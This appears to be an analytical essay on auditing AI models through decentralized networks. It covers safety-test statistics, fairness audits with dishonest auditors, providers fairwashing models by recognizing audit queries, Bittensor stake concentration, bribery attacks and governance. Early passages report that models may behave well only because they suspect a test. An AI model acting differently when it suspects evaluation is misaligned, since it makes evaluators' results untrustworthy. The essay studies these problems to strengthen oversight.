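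Finding no failures proves much less. If 200 randomly chosen conversations contain none, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. A model that misbehaves in one conversation in 100,000 would pass such a test 99.8% of the time, but would misbehave about ten times a day if it handled a million conversations daily. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. These figures hold only if the tests are a random sample of real use, which scenarios written for a contest are not.

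The model may also behave well only because it recognizes the test. When Anthropic tried to make Petri's scenarios more realistic, the rate at which Claude models showed suspicion of a test fell by a median of 47%. The changes also made some opportunities for bad behavior so subtle that models missed them. A good score can therefore mean that a model noticed an opportunity to misbehave and declined it, suspected a test, or missed the opportunity.

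A participant who does no work can't earn a reward for finding failures, but an evaluator paid to check for safety can report "no problems found" without running any tests. The network can discourage this by planting failures for evaluators to find, though it can plant only failures that somebody has already thought of. An unclaimed reward for new failures is some evidence of safety, and the evidence is stronger if the reward is large and many skilled people have tried to win it.

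A network can truthfully certify a narrower claim, such as that a particular version of a model passed 200 named scenarios on a certain date. The certificate becomes less useful once the scenarios are public and developers can train on them. Even then, a confirmed failure remains a fact about the version that produced it.

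## Is a joint audit sound if some auditors work for the provider?

An auditor can prove that a model is unfair only by comparing its decisions about many people, whereas one conversation can prove that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. If a bank's model rejects one woman's loan application, the reason may be that her income is too low. The verdict of a joint audit therefore depends on counts that each auditor has to accept from the others.

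### Why auditors pool their results

A common measure of fairness is *demographic parity*, which compares how often a model gives a positive decision to two groups. A decision is positive when the model finds what it is looking for, even if that is something bad, such as toxicity. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, used the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to look for toxic comments. It flagged 20.8% of comments about Christians and 43.6% of comments about Muslims, a gap of 0.208 − 0.436 = −0.228. The researchers call a model fair if the gap is between −0.05 and 0.05.

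Demographic parity doesn't depend on whether the decisions are correct. If the comments about Muslims really were abusive more often, a perfectly accurate moderator would also have a gap. *Equality of opportunity* avoids this by comparing only cases that deserve a positive decision, but auditors then need to know which cases those are.

An audit needs many queries that resemble the model's real use. Hospitals have patient records and employers have job applications, but each organization's data covers only part of the population, and privacy rules may prevent sharing it. Biswas and colleagues simulated 20 honest auditors who tested the comment moderator. When the auditors had similar comments, the middle 90% of their estimates of the gap spanned 0.14. When their comments differed greatly, the span grew to 1.81, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction.

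Auditors who pool their results have a larger and more varied sample. De Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024) found in *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* that sharing results generally makes honest auditors' estimates more accurate, but planning all the queries together can make those estimates worse as the number of auditors grows.

The auditors don't have to share the queries themselves. Each can report four counts: how many queries it sent about each group, and how many of these got a positive decision. But they must add up the counts, not average their separate estimates. In this invented example, the first auditor has mostly polite comments and the second mostly heated ones:

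| | Flagged in group A | Flagged in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor | 138 of 900 (15.3%) | 44 of 400 (11.0%) | +0.043 |
| Second auditor | 70 of 100 (70.0%) | 392 of 600 (65.3%) | +0.047 |
| Average of the two gaps | | | +0.045 |
| Sum of the counts | 208 of 1,000 (20.8%) | 436 of 1,000 (43.6%) | −0.228 |

Both auditors would find the model fair, and averaging their results would lead to the same conclusion. The sum gives a different result, the one a single auditor with all 2,000 comments would get. It differs from the average because most comments about group A came from the polite source and most comments about group B came from the heated one.

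The example also shows a limit of demographic parity, since the model treated the groups almost alike within each source.

### Inventing decisions

A provider can fairwash a model by answering auditors' queries differently from customers'. In a joint audit, it can also do so by placing an employee, contractor or paid affiliate among the auditors.

A dishonest auditor can invent decisions without querying the model. If it adds 690 negative decisions about group B to the honest auditors' totals in the table, group B's rate falls to 436 / 1,690, or 25.8%, and the gap shrinks to −0.05, the edge of "fair". It can get the same gap with fewer invented decisions by adding 290 positive ones about group A instead, which raises that group's rate to 498 / 1,290, or 38.6%.

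The others can't easily spot the lie, because an honest auditor might also have comments about only one group. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors who each reported once, each dishonest auditor claimed as many decisions as the largest honest one. Two dishonest auditors were enough to move the comment moderator's gap into the fair range, and a third pushed it past zero.

The median offers good protection only when honest auditors roughly agree. If five honest auditors find that the model flags 43%, 44%, 45%, 46% and 47% of comments about group B, two liars who report 0% move the median only from 45% to 44%. If the honest rates are 10%, 20%, 45%, 60% and 85%, the same two liars move it from 45% to 20%. The trimmed mean has a similar problem, and the extreme values it drops may come from honest auditors whose unusual data the audit needs.

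### Comparing each auditor with its own past

Biswas and colleagues' system, AUDITOPUS, compares auditors with their own earlier reports instead of with one another. The audit proceeds in rounds:

1. Each auditor sends the model 300 new queries, drawn at random from its own collection.
2. It signs its updated counts and sends them to a few other auditors, who pass them on.
3. Each recipient checks three figures in the new results against that auditor's past: the share of queries about group A, and the rate of positive decisions in each group.
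4. It gives the new results a weight of 1 / (1 + *S*)², where *S* is the largest of the three deviations, measured in standard deviations and capped at 8. An auditor's first report gets full weight.
5. It adds up the weighted counts and calculates the gap.

Suppose the model has so far flagged 20% of an auditor's comments about group A. We would expect about 30 flags among 150 new comments, with a standard deviation of 4.9. If the auditor reports 35, the deviation is about 1 and the weight is about a quarter. If it reports 150, the deviation reaches the cap and the weight is 1/81, or about 1%.

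The simulated liars are easy to catch this way because they keep changing their reports. In the first round, they know nothing about the others' results, so they claim that half the decisions in each group were positive. Then they typically claim that every decision about one group was positive and every decision about the other was negative. As the gap approaches zero, they adjust their numbers again.

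### How often the liars won

Biswas and colleagues tested the system with 20 honest auditors and 1 to 19 dishonest ones. Besides the comment moderator, they audited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies in a data set called Bias in Bios. Every gap they chose was outside the fair range, so a verdict of "fair" was always wrong. The table shows how often the audits reached it:

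| What the model decided | True gap | No defense | Median | Trimmed mean | AUDITOPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bias in Bios* | | | | | |
| Nurse or not, men and women | −0.272 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Physician or not, women and men | −0.148 | 97% | 46% | 71% | 0% |
| Teacher or not, men and women | −0.063 | 100% | 20% | 53% | 9% |
| All three | | 97% | 24% | 41% | 3% |
| *Comment moderation* | | | | | |
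| Toxic or not, Christians and Muslims | −0.228 | 95% | 42% | 63% | 0% |
| Toxic or not, Christians and Jews | −0.190 | 99% | 33% | 35% | 0% |
| Toxic or not, Black and white people | −0.060 | 97% | 68% | 80% | 78% |
| All three | | 97% | 48% | 59% | 26% |

Lying auditors never caused AUDITOPUS to give a wrong result when the gap was large, even when 19 of the 39 auditors lied. Without a defense, two liars were enough to make every audit on Bias in Bios give a wrong result.

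Gaps close to the limit are much harder to judge. On comments about Black and white people, where the true gap was only 0.010 outside the fair range, AUDITOPUS did worse than the median. It wrongly called the model fair in half the audits even when nobody lied. AUDITOPUS gives less weight to honest results that vary by chance, and this alone moved the estimate by an average of 0.010. A third verdict, "too close to call", could prevent some of these errors.

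The experiments also needed an honest majority. At the end, a single party, such as a regulator, collected every auditor's estimate of the gap and took the median. Dishonest auditors always reported zero, so if they had been the majority, the median would have been zero however well the honest auditors had weighted the counts. That single party also has to be honest, even though the auditors exchange their counts without a central server.

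### A liar who never changes its story

Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who stay consistent can evade defenses based on past behavior, but argue that these attackers lose the flexibility they need to cancel out the honest results. In their simulation of a single exchange, however, two liars succeeded with fixed numbers, which suggests that attackers don't need much flexibility. A liar who works for the provider may also know the model's true gap before the audit starts.

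The AUDITOPUS experiments didn't include a consistent liar, but we can use the formula to estimate how much weight one's reports would get. Suppose a liar reports 300 negative decisions about group B in every round. The first report gets full weight. The second gets a weight of 0.34, because the formula allows for uncertainty when there is little history. The weight rises to 0.67 by the eleventh report and continues toward 1.

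Honest auditors do worse. About two times in three, chance alone makes at least one of their three figures stray by more than one standard deviation, so their later reports get an average weight of only about 0.22. Over 40 rounds, including the first, honest reports would keep about 24% of their weight and the liar's about 72%. AUDITOPUS would therefore help the liar. In the earlier example, about 230 invented decisions would have the same effect as 690 without the defense.

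A lying auditor can also keep submitting decisions after honest auditors have run out of comments. In the audit of comments about Christians and Muslims, an average honest auditor had about 2,900 comments and would run out after ten rounds. The audit continues until the largest collection is used up, and a liar can invent 300 decisions in every round until then.

Using fewer, larger rounds doesn't help, because it leaves less history to compare. When the researchers raised the number of queries per round from 300 to 3,000, six liars succeeded in 40% of the audits on the teacher question. Limiting each auditor's total would reduce the damage, but it would also limit honest auditors with large collections.

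AUDITOPUS also assumes that the liars don't coordinate, although they all work with the same provider. In the simulation, several liars often push the gap too far and then correct for one another, which makes their reports more erratic and easier to detect. A provider could prevent this by giving each liar fixed numbers to report. It might also bribe an auditor who started out honest. The system rules out fake identities by admitting only approved members who know who the others are, but somebody has to notice that an applicant has ties to the provider.

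### When the provider recognizes the audit

A provider that can tell audit queries from ordinary ones can cheat even if every auditor is honest. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes how a platform could use a more lenient moderation model during an audit and switch back afterward.

A provider may need very few false answers to hide a gap between two groups. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that a provider can hide a gap of 0.01 by changing two answers in an audit with 200 queries about each group. By the same formula, reducing a gap of −0.228 to −0.05 takes 36 changes out of 400.

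Biswas and colleagues assume that the provider can't recognize the auditors' queries, because the queries come from private collections. But language models can often recognize tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Real job applications would probably be harder to recognize than the published tests in that study, but a provider can also look for accounts that send hundreds of similar queries.

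Meta appears to have used a similar tactic with its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements. Citing internal documents, a Reuters report published by Carrier Management (2025) says Meta knew that Japanese regulators were searching the library for scams. Its staff identified the search terms people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads, repeated those searches and deleted the ads that came up. The stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta denied that this was misleading, because it had also removed the ads from its platforms. Even so, a regulator who saw fewer scams in those searches couldn't assume that scams had fallen as much elsewhere.

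Auditors can compare the answers they receive with data the provider doesn't know they have, or with a second source they trust, as *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes. Godinot and colleagues instead hide which answers the auditor will check. The provider must answer a long list of queries and commit to the answers. The auditor then picks a random part of the list and fetches those answers by *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method that keeps its choice secret. The auditor includes some queries whose true answers it already knows, for example from an ordinary customer account, so that it can detect altered answers.

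They calculated how this would work on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, if a provider wanted to hide half of a racial gap. In an ordinary audit, the provider would change 39 answers, and an auditor with 50 known answers would have a 68% chance of catching it. With the hidden selection, the provider would change 156 answers, and the auditor's chance of catching it would rise to 90%.

The second figure is probably too high. The theorem behind the calculation gives a sufficient number of changes, not the smallest number the provider needs. By ordinary sampling theory, about 94 changes would give the provider an 80% chance of passing, and the auditor's chance of catching it would be only about 75%. The list is also twice as long as the audit, so the share of altered answers rises much less than their number.

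Detection is hardest when one group is small. On a data set of social media posts where the smaller group made up 8% of the list, the researchers estimated a 2.8% chance of catching the provider, even with 50 known answers.

### Checking an auditor's raw results

A hidden selection protects against a dishonest provider but not against an auditor who invents counts. To catch that auditor, the other auditors need evidence of what the model answered. *VCT* (2026), a proposal for verifiable chat records, points out that screenshots are easy to forge and that people can edit exported text.

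The provider could sign every answer instead. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes signatures that tie a response to the exact request behind it. An auditor that claimed 690 negative decisions would then have to produce 690 signed answers. This would stop an auditor that lies without the provider's help, perhaps because it benefits from the model's discrimination. But the provider could still sign whatever answers an auditor working for it needs.

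Checking signed answers also requires the queries, which may contain patient records or job applications. An auditor could publish hashes of the queries and reveal only a random sample, but this still exposes some people's data. Hashes of short queries can also reveal them, because anyone can hash likely queries and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to each query before hashing makes such guessing impractical.

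If the auditors can agree on a shared list of queries, they can also check each other's counts against the provider's committed answers. An auditor could tell the others which entries it used, and they could look up the same answers and repeat the count. To cheat, the provider would have to falsify its answers for everyone, which would be easier to catch using queries whose correct answers the auditors already know. But every auditor would see the queries on the list, so it couldn't include confidential records.

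Zero-knowledge proofs can protect the records better. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a system that records commitments to customers' queries and the model's decisions. The provider later proves that these decisions were fair and came from the certified model, without revealing the queries to the auditor. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) warns that a provider can still forge the initial fairness check if it chooses the test data, although the later check of customers' queries doesn't depend on that choice.

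Even perfect proof that the model gave the reported answers wouldn't stop an auditor from choosing misleading queries. A dishonest auditor could collect 690 polite comments about Muslims, send them to the model and truthfully report that it flagged none. Every signature would be genuine, and the results would stay consistent from round to round. To prevent this, the auditors would have to agree beforehand how to draw each sample and how much weight to give it. For example, a hospital might draw patient records at random, and its sample might be weighted by its number of patients. Someone with access to the hospital's records would then have to confirm that it had followed these rules.

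## How few participants can decide the result together?

A joint audit can give each member one vote, but an open network usually weights votes by the tokens each participant has staked. Three dishonest evaluators can outvote five hundred honest ones if the three hold more than half of the stake. An honest-majority guarantee therefore depends on how many independent owners it takes to control a majority of the stake.

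### Counting owners

The *smallest controlling coalition* is the smallest number of independent owners who together hold enough stake to decide a result. The University of Edinburgh Blockchain Lab's *Consensus Layer* uses the more common name, the Nakamoto coefficient, and sets the threshold at more than 50% of the relevant resource.

Suppose eight accounts hold 24%, 18%, 14%, 12%, 10%, 8%, 7% and 7% of the stake. The three largest have 56%, so three accounts can decide the result. A thousand new accounts with one token each would hardly change this. But if one person owns the first, second and fifth accounts, that person has 52% and can decide the result alone. The public ledger shows each account's balance but not who owns it.

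The number also depends on the voting rule. If the network required 65% instead, it would take the four largest accounts to pass a result, but the two largest, with a combined 42%, could block one.

On Bittensor, a group with less than half of the stake can sometimes change a score. The consensus is the highest weight that at least half of the stake supports. Bittensor's documentation says a dishonest minority can't lower it for an honest worker, which is true if the honest evaluators all agree, but not always if they disagree. Suppose the two largest accounts in the example give a good worker zero, the two smallest honestly give it 0.2, and the other four honestly give it 0.4. Only 44% of the stake supports 0.4, so the consensus is 0.2. It would have been 0.4 if the two largest had honestly given the worker 0.4.

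A dishonest minority can also grow, because rewards add to stake. Bittensor's simulations suggest this is easier when scores vary. To keep 60% of the stake, honest participants needed their workers to do 73% of the useful work when scores varied widely, but only 60% when scores didn't vary.

### Bittensor before February 2025

Lui and Sun measured how concentrated Bittensor's stake was, using about 6.7 million daily records of 121,567 wallets (accounts) in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 12, 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority.

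Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI project, which might benefit if Bittensor looked bad. Their data come from public records, so others can check them. But the headline figures make control look more concentrated than it was among evaluators, because most of the wallets belonged to workers, who need little stake and don't vote. Among evaluators alone, the richest 1% of wallets held a median of 66% of the stake, ranging from 30% to 98%.

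We also can't tell from percentages how many wallets would have to cooperate. A subnet has room for only 256 participants by default, but Lui and Sun counted 10,000 to 20,000 wallets in some subnets, so their totals probably include many that had already left. One percent of 20,000 wallets is 200, far more than the "handful" they mention.

Another measure in the study, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, gives a better idea of how many wallets it takes to form a majority. It is the sum of the squares of all holders' shares, so ten equal holders would score 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. The median score for evaluators was 0.06. If four wallets held a majority, the score would be at least 4 × 0.125², or 0.0625, so a majority in a subnet that scores 0.06 takes at least five wallets. The most concentrated subnet scored 0.47, so one or two wallets must have held a majority there.

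Each wallet may also vote with tokens from many backers, who can move their tokens to another evaluator. This gives backers some control, but only if they notice misconduct and care about it more than about their returns.

### Does stake buy pay?

Lui and Sun also calculated the correlations between stake, rewards and performance within each subnet.

| | Evaluators | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
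| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | About 0 |
| Performance and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Researchers conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth much more than quality. The strong link between stake and reward is expected for evaluators, because the rules pay them in proportion to stake.

The figures for workers are harder to interpret. The formula for workers' pay, which Lui and Sun reproduce, doesn't include a worker's own stake. The correlation may instead arise because successful workers keep their earnings staked, which Maymin reports is common.

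In this study, a worker's "performance" is the share of its weight that remains after the network cuts scores above the consensus. This doesn't measure quality, because a poor worker can have a perfect figure if all the evaluators agree that it deserves very little. The weak correlation between performance and reward is therefore poor evidence that good workers went unrewarded.

### After the Dynamic TAO upgrade

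Lui and Sun's data end the day before an upgrade called Dynamic TAO, which gave each subnet its own token. To stake in a subnet, a participant pays TAO into a pool and receives the subnet's tokens. Maymin puts the total value of these tokens at about $1.4 billion in March 2026, an average of $11 million for each of the 128 subnets. At that price, half of an average subnet's tokens would cost about $5.5 million.

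Buying that many would cost more, because the price rises with each purchase. The software sets the price so that the amount of TAO in the pool times the number of subnet tokens in it stays constant. If a pool holds 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens, a buyer who takes 5,000 of the tokens must add 1,000 TAO to keep the product at 10 million, and the price of a token goes from 0.1 TAO to 0.4. The rising price protects a subnet against a sudden takeover by a newcomer, but not against early participants who already own a large share.

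Measurements since the upgrade are less thorough. TAO Outsider, a blog for investors, estimates that the ten largest evaluators hold about 34% of all stake. Even if that is right, a few of them could hold a majority of the stake in a single subnet. The trading site Taoswap now shows the minimum number of holders needed to control each subnet, according to TAO Daily's *Taoswap Introduces New Subnet Indices to Measure Decentralization in Bittensor*.

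Owners can also have ties that wallet counts don't show. TAO Daily's *Grayscale Files Amended S-1 for Bittensor Trust* reports that a filing for a proposed investment fund lists Digital Currency Group as a concentration risk. The company is reportedly one of the largest holders of TAO and has invested in other Bittensor projects.

Research on other blockchains shows that measured concentration depends on what researchers count. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared two tokens, LINK and UNI, and found that an apparent sixfold gap in ownership concentration came from tokens held by the projects themselves. Aldridge (2026), in *Where Does Ethereum Validators' Money Go?*, traced where money goes after it leaves the wallets of those who run the Ethereum blockchain, because many wallets may still send most of their money to a few places.

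### A bribe that costs nothing

Someone without a majority can try to buy one. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a way to do this for free on a network that pays voters for siding with the majority. The idea came from the researcher Andrew Miller.

Suppose 100 voters with equal stakes decide whether a summary is good or bad. Each earns $10 for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. The summary is bad, but the worker who wrote it promises $11 to everyone who votes "good" if "good" loses. Each voter then faces these payments:

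| | You vote "bad" | You vote "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "bad" | $10 | $11, from the briber |
| Most others vote "good" | $0 | $10 |

Voting "good" pays more whatever the others do, because the briber covers the voters' losses if the bribe fails. If everyone reasons this way, "good" wins, the network pays the $10 rewards and the briber owes nothing.

The briber still needs enough money to make the promise believable. If "good" lost by 49 votes to 51, the briber would owe 49 × $11, or $539. The briber could lock this money in a blockchain program that pays out automatically, so voters wouldn't have to trust the briber to pay. Soóki-Tóth et al. (2025) study the effect of cheap bribery programs like this on the incentives of those who run a blockchain.

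The argument assumes that voters care only about these payments. Some may be honest anyway, and Buterin suggests this may be why Bitcoin has survived even though a similar bribe could work there. Voters who own the network's tokens might also refuse the bribe because a scandal would lower the tokens' price.

That restraint is weaker when ownership is widely spread. Suppose a successful attack would cost a small holder $5,000, but their vote has only a one in 1,000 chance of changing the result. Accepting a bribe to support the attack then costs them $5 on average. Someone who owned half the tokens would lose far more if the attack succeeded and have much more influence on the result. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) makes this argument about Bitcoin and similar networks. Members of a larger controlling coalition may be cheaper to bribe, although the coalition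 is harder to organize in secret.

The forum post *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* argues that even the simple voting game may have some resistance to bribes. One possible defense is a counteroffer, in which a rival promises $12 to everyone who votes "bad" if "bad" loses. Voters on either side then earn more in the minority than in the majority, so we would expect a close vote, after which one of the two bribers has to pay almost half of the voters. But a customer who paid 5 cents for the summary has little reason to finance a counteroffer.

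### Four defenses and their weaknesses

**Deposits** raise the amount the briber must promise. If voters lose $100 for siding with the minority, the bribe has to exceed $110 to cover the lost deposit and the missed reward. At $111 per voter, the briber would need $5,439 instead of $539. But the briber still pays nothing if the attack succeeds, and the honest minority loses its deposits. Buterin describes a version by Paul Sztorc in which the minority loses more the closer the vote is.

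**Appeals** let a losing side ask for another vote. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, favors larger panels and higher fees at each appeal, so that corrupting a result becomes more expensive as the dispute continues. But if the last appeal is a vote of all token holders, the briber can make them the same offer. Buterin also considers an endless series of votes, in which each round decides whom to reward for the previous one. He found that this is fragile too, because if voters expected a briber to pay everyone in some distant round, those in all the earlier rounds would have a reason to cooperate.

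**Secret ballots** stop voters from following a large holder's vote while voting is open. But under commit-reveal, the ballots become public afterward, so a briber can see whom to pay. A voter can also prove its choice early by giving the briber the secret number that seals the vote. Keeping ballots secret forever would make bribery harder, but the network would need another way to work out who voted with the majority and should be paid. Choosing a random panel in secret doesn't help much, because the briber can make a public offer to whoever is on it.

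**Splitting the network** is a last resort. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) points out that a large enough attacker can still exploit many voting systems that resist smaller attackers. If that happens, honest participants can copy the ledger, remove the attacker's tokens, and continue on the copy. Users then choose between the two versions, and the attacker may be left with worthless tokens.

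This works only if users find out which side was right. They might do so for a well-known public fact, but few customers would reread thousands of summaries to check whether the scores were honest. Copying a ledger also doesn't copy dollars held in a bank, or bring back a payment that a dishonest worker has already spent.

### The Ukraine vote

A disputed vote in March 2025 shows how some of these defenses work. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, uses UMA to settle disputes about who won. UMA's token holders vote in proportion to their stake. Their votes stay sealed until the end, and voters in the minority pay a penalty. An answer needs 65% of the votes to pass.

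The dispute was about whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about $7 million had been traded on the question. No deal had yet met the conditions, but the result of the vote was "yes".

Critics accused a large token holder of manipulating the vote. ForkLog, citing a journalist's account of a statement by the Polymarket team, reported that one holder had used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes. According to Cryptonewz (2025), UMA's supporters denied that this was an attack and said the system had worked as intended. Malwa (2025) reported that Polymarket agreed the market had settled too soon but refused refunds because it didn't consider this a "market failure".

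There is strong evidence that the result was wrong, since even Polymarket conceded that no deal had been confirmed, but weaker evidence that one person decided it. A holder with 25% of the votes needed support from voters with at least another 40% to reach the threshold. Some of those voters may have misread the rules, and others may have had their own bets. Voters also had a reason to side with a large holder if they could guess its choice, because those in the minority were penalized. Sealed votes don't prevent this, because people can announce their votes or argue for them in public.

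UMA's votes were concentrated enough for a small group to decide disputes. *SoK* reports that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest more than 65%. The top five could therefore block any answer, and the top 13 could pass one. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, June 2026) reports that nine holders controlled half of the voting power.

Many voters also bet on the questions they decide. A Wall Street Journal analysis in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over a year, at least one voter had bet on the result. The analysis doesn't show how many of these votes changed a result, and it may undercount conflicts because it couldn't link every voter to an account.

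A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and blamed the complaints on people who had lost bets. A voter known as Scout, who admitted betting on disputes he voted on, argued that people without bets spend "five minutes max" on research. Careful checking does take time that a small reward may not cover. But a bet gives a voter a reason to find the truth only until he chooses a side, after which he has a reason to defend that side.

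Polymarket's new system can still use UMA to settle bets, along with the data service Chainlink and other sources, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026).

### Can a network limit large holders?

Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's counted stake at the 88th percentile, the amount that 88% of wallets do not exceed. In their simulation, the cap raised the median share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. Gentler rules, such as counting the logarithm of each stake, only doubled or tripled it.

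The simulation left all tokens in their original wallets, but a cap gives large holders a reason to split their stake, as do other rules that favor small holders. With a cap of 50 tokens, an owner of 1,000 could keep full voting weight by using 20 accounts. Registration fees and limited places would make this more expensive on Bittensor, but a large holder could probably afford it. The cap might then mainly reduce the influence of honest owners who don't split their tokens. The 20% figure also includes workers' wallets, so it doesn't show how many evaluators would have to cooperate.

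*Rethinking Collaborative Trust for Verifiably Decentralized Blockchain Systems* proposes paying participants more for working with many different partners and less for always working with the same group. Each account builds up a score for varied collaboration, and its owner can't easily transfer that score to another account. The design aims to make fake partners useless and to give small participants a better chance.

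But varied partners aren't necessarily independent. A dishonest evaluator could earn the reward by rotating through a large circle of friends, and evaluators who choose their own partners might agree on scores before submitting them. The proposal doesn't explain how people could find partners without revealing who they are. It also says that stable groups are often more efficient and that some services, such as cloud computing, may need them. Running AI models for customers is a similar business.

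Liu and colleagues would instead penalize a dishonest majority. Anyone who thinks a vote was wrong could post a bond and appeal to trusted reviewers, who could take the stake of those who voted for a false answer and use it to compensate the victims. UMA can't do this, because it treats the majority's answer as correct. A majority that cheats in UMA loses money only if the token price falls, and a lower price makes the next attack cheaper.

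They also compared the possible gain from a false result with the stake needed to control the vote. The gain was larger in 24 of 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets. They estimated it from all the money at stake in a market, which is more than one attacker would usually win. But an attacker who already has allies doesn't need to buy the full 65%.

Trusted reviewers can punish a false answer to a factual question, such as whether somebody signed a deal. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous questions, which have no single correct answer, and whether a summary is good is often such a question. Their design would also send disputes straight to the reviewers when the network's total stake is too small to secure them, so a small trusted group would decide the cases involving the most money.

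## Who can change or stop the network, and who answers for harm?

Even if a network's stake is spread so widely that no small group can win a vote, a few people may still control the network, because anyone who can change the program that counts the votes can change the result.

### Control without a majority of the stake

Bittensor's scoring rule counts a weight only if at least half of the stake supports it, and that threshold is a software setting. According to Bittensor's *Running a subnet*, changing it requires "root" privileges, which give full administrative power over the blockchain. These privileges belong to the *Triumvirate*, the three keyholders, any two of whom can pause the blockchain. The Triumvirate can also use them to limit the number of evaluators in a subnet or cut off its share of newly issued TAO.

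Each subnet's owner also decides what workers must produce and how evaluators should score it. An owner can shift every evaluator's scores, without holding any stake, by hiding a preference for its own product in the scoring code. Evaluators can refuse to install the code, but one that refuses alone will stray from the consensus and lose pay. Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)*, an unofficial set of norms from March 2026, says owners should publish code that outsiders can run and should not do the scoring on their own servers.

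The approved computers that write the ledger are another point of control. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* explains that more than two thirds of their voting weight must agree before an entry becomes final. One foundation runs all of these computers, so this rule doesn't protect users as it would if many independent parties ran them. Blockworks identifies the operator as the Rao Foundation, while Learn Bittensor, a guide to the network, identifies it as the Opentensor Foundation. Administrators can also change which computers are approved.

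Other points of control lie outside the blockchain. If the publisher with a manuscript reaches the network through a website, the site's owner can hide some workers, raise the price or request a cheaper model. If most workers rent their machines from one cloud company, that company can disconnect them by closing their accounts, even though the ledger lists hundreds of workers with different owners.

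### From a senate to three keys

Bittensor once had a single administrative key, and anyone who stole it could have taken over the network. A December 2024 version of Bittensor's *Governance* describes a replacement with two bodies. The Triumvirate, whose members worked for the Opentensor Foundation, proposed changes. The Senate, made up of the evaluators with the most stake behind them, then had to approve each change. To force through a change, an attacker would have needed a Triumvirate member's key and a majority of the Senate.

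The current version of Bittensor's *Governance* says that developers have removed the Senate's voting software and that no voting takes place on the blockchain today. It also describes a planned system that wasn't running as of mid-2026.

| | December 2024 documentation | Mid-2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes changes | The Triumvirate | The Triumvirate | About 20 selected members |
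| Who must approve them | A majority of the Senate | Two of the three Triumvirate members | Two of the three Triumvirate members |
| What other voters can do | Reject a change by withholding approval | Nothing | Cancel a change with at least 51% against |
| What happens if they don't vote | The change fails | They have no vote | The change takes effect after 24 hours |

Token holders therefore had more formal protection in 2024 than they have now. The planned system would restore some of it by giving a vote to up to 16 leading subnet owners and 16 leading evaluators. But opponents would have only one to two days to organize a majority, and this review would add no protection until the voting seats were filled.

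The foundation hasn't published the keyholders' names, according to Blockworks. Bittensor's developer documentation from April 2026 describes them as trusted developers who have held their keys since early in the network's history. It says the arrangement is centralized and helped get the network started.

### Why Covenant AI left

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI, one of the most prominent developers on Bittensor, announced that it was leaving the network, where it had trained the large language model Covenant-72B. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre" and accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping effective control of the Triumvirate and making changes without consensus.

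The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, taking away the company's power to moderate its own chat channels, retiring its subnet infrastructure without its agreement, and making large token sales to put pressure on it. The price of TAO fell 15% within two hours of the announcement.

Steeves replied the next day that he couldn't suspend payments and had no privileges beyond those of ordinary token holders, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's three subnets because, he said, the subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all the rewards meant for workers. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting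 posts he described as honest criticism, but denied removing Dare as a moderator. He said he didn't know what the accusation about infrastructure meant. He didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

Part of the disagreement may come from how Bittensor pays subnets. A subnet's share of new TAO depends on the average recent price of its token, and selling the token lowers the price. A large holder can reduce a subnet's income by selling, without any administrative power. Outsiders can check the size of Steeves's sales on the public ledger, but it doesn't record what he and the keyholders said to one another. Documentation from November 2026 describes a switch that lets administrators cut off a subnet's payments, but it doesn't show whether the switch existed in April or whether Steeves could have used it.

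Steeves's formal position gives no clear answer either. Blockworks reports that in February 2026 he stepped down as head of the Opentensor Foundation, which employs the keyholders. But it also lists him as a core developer at the Rao Foundation, which develops the blockchain's software.

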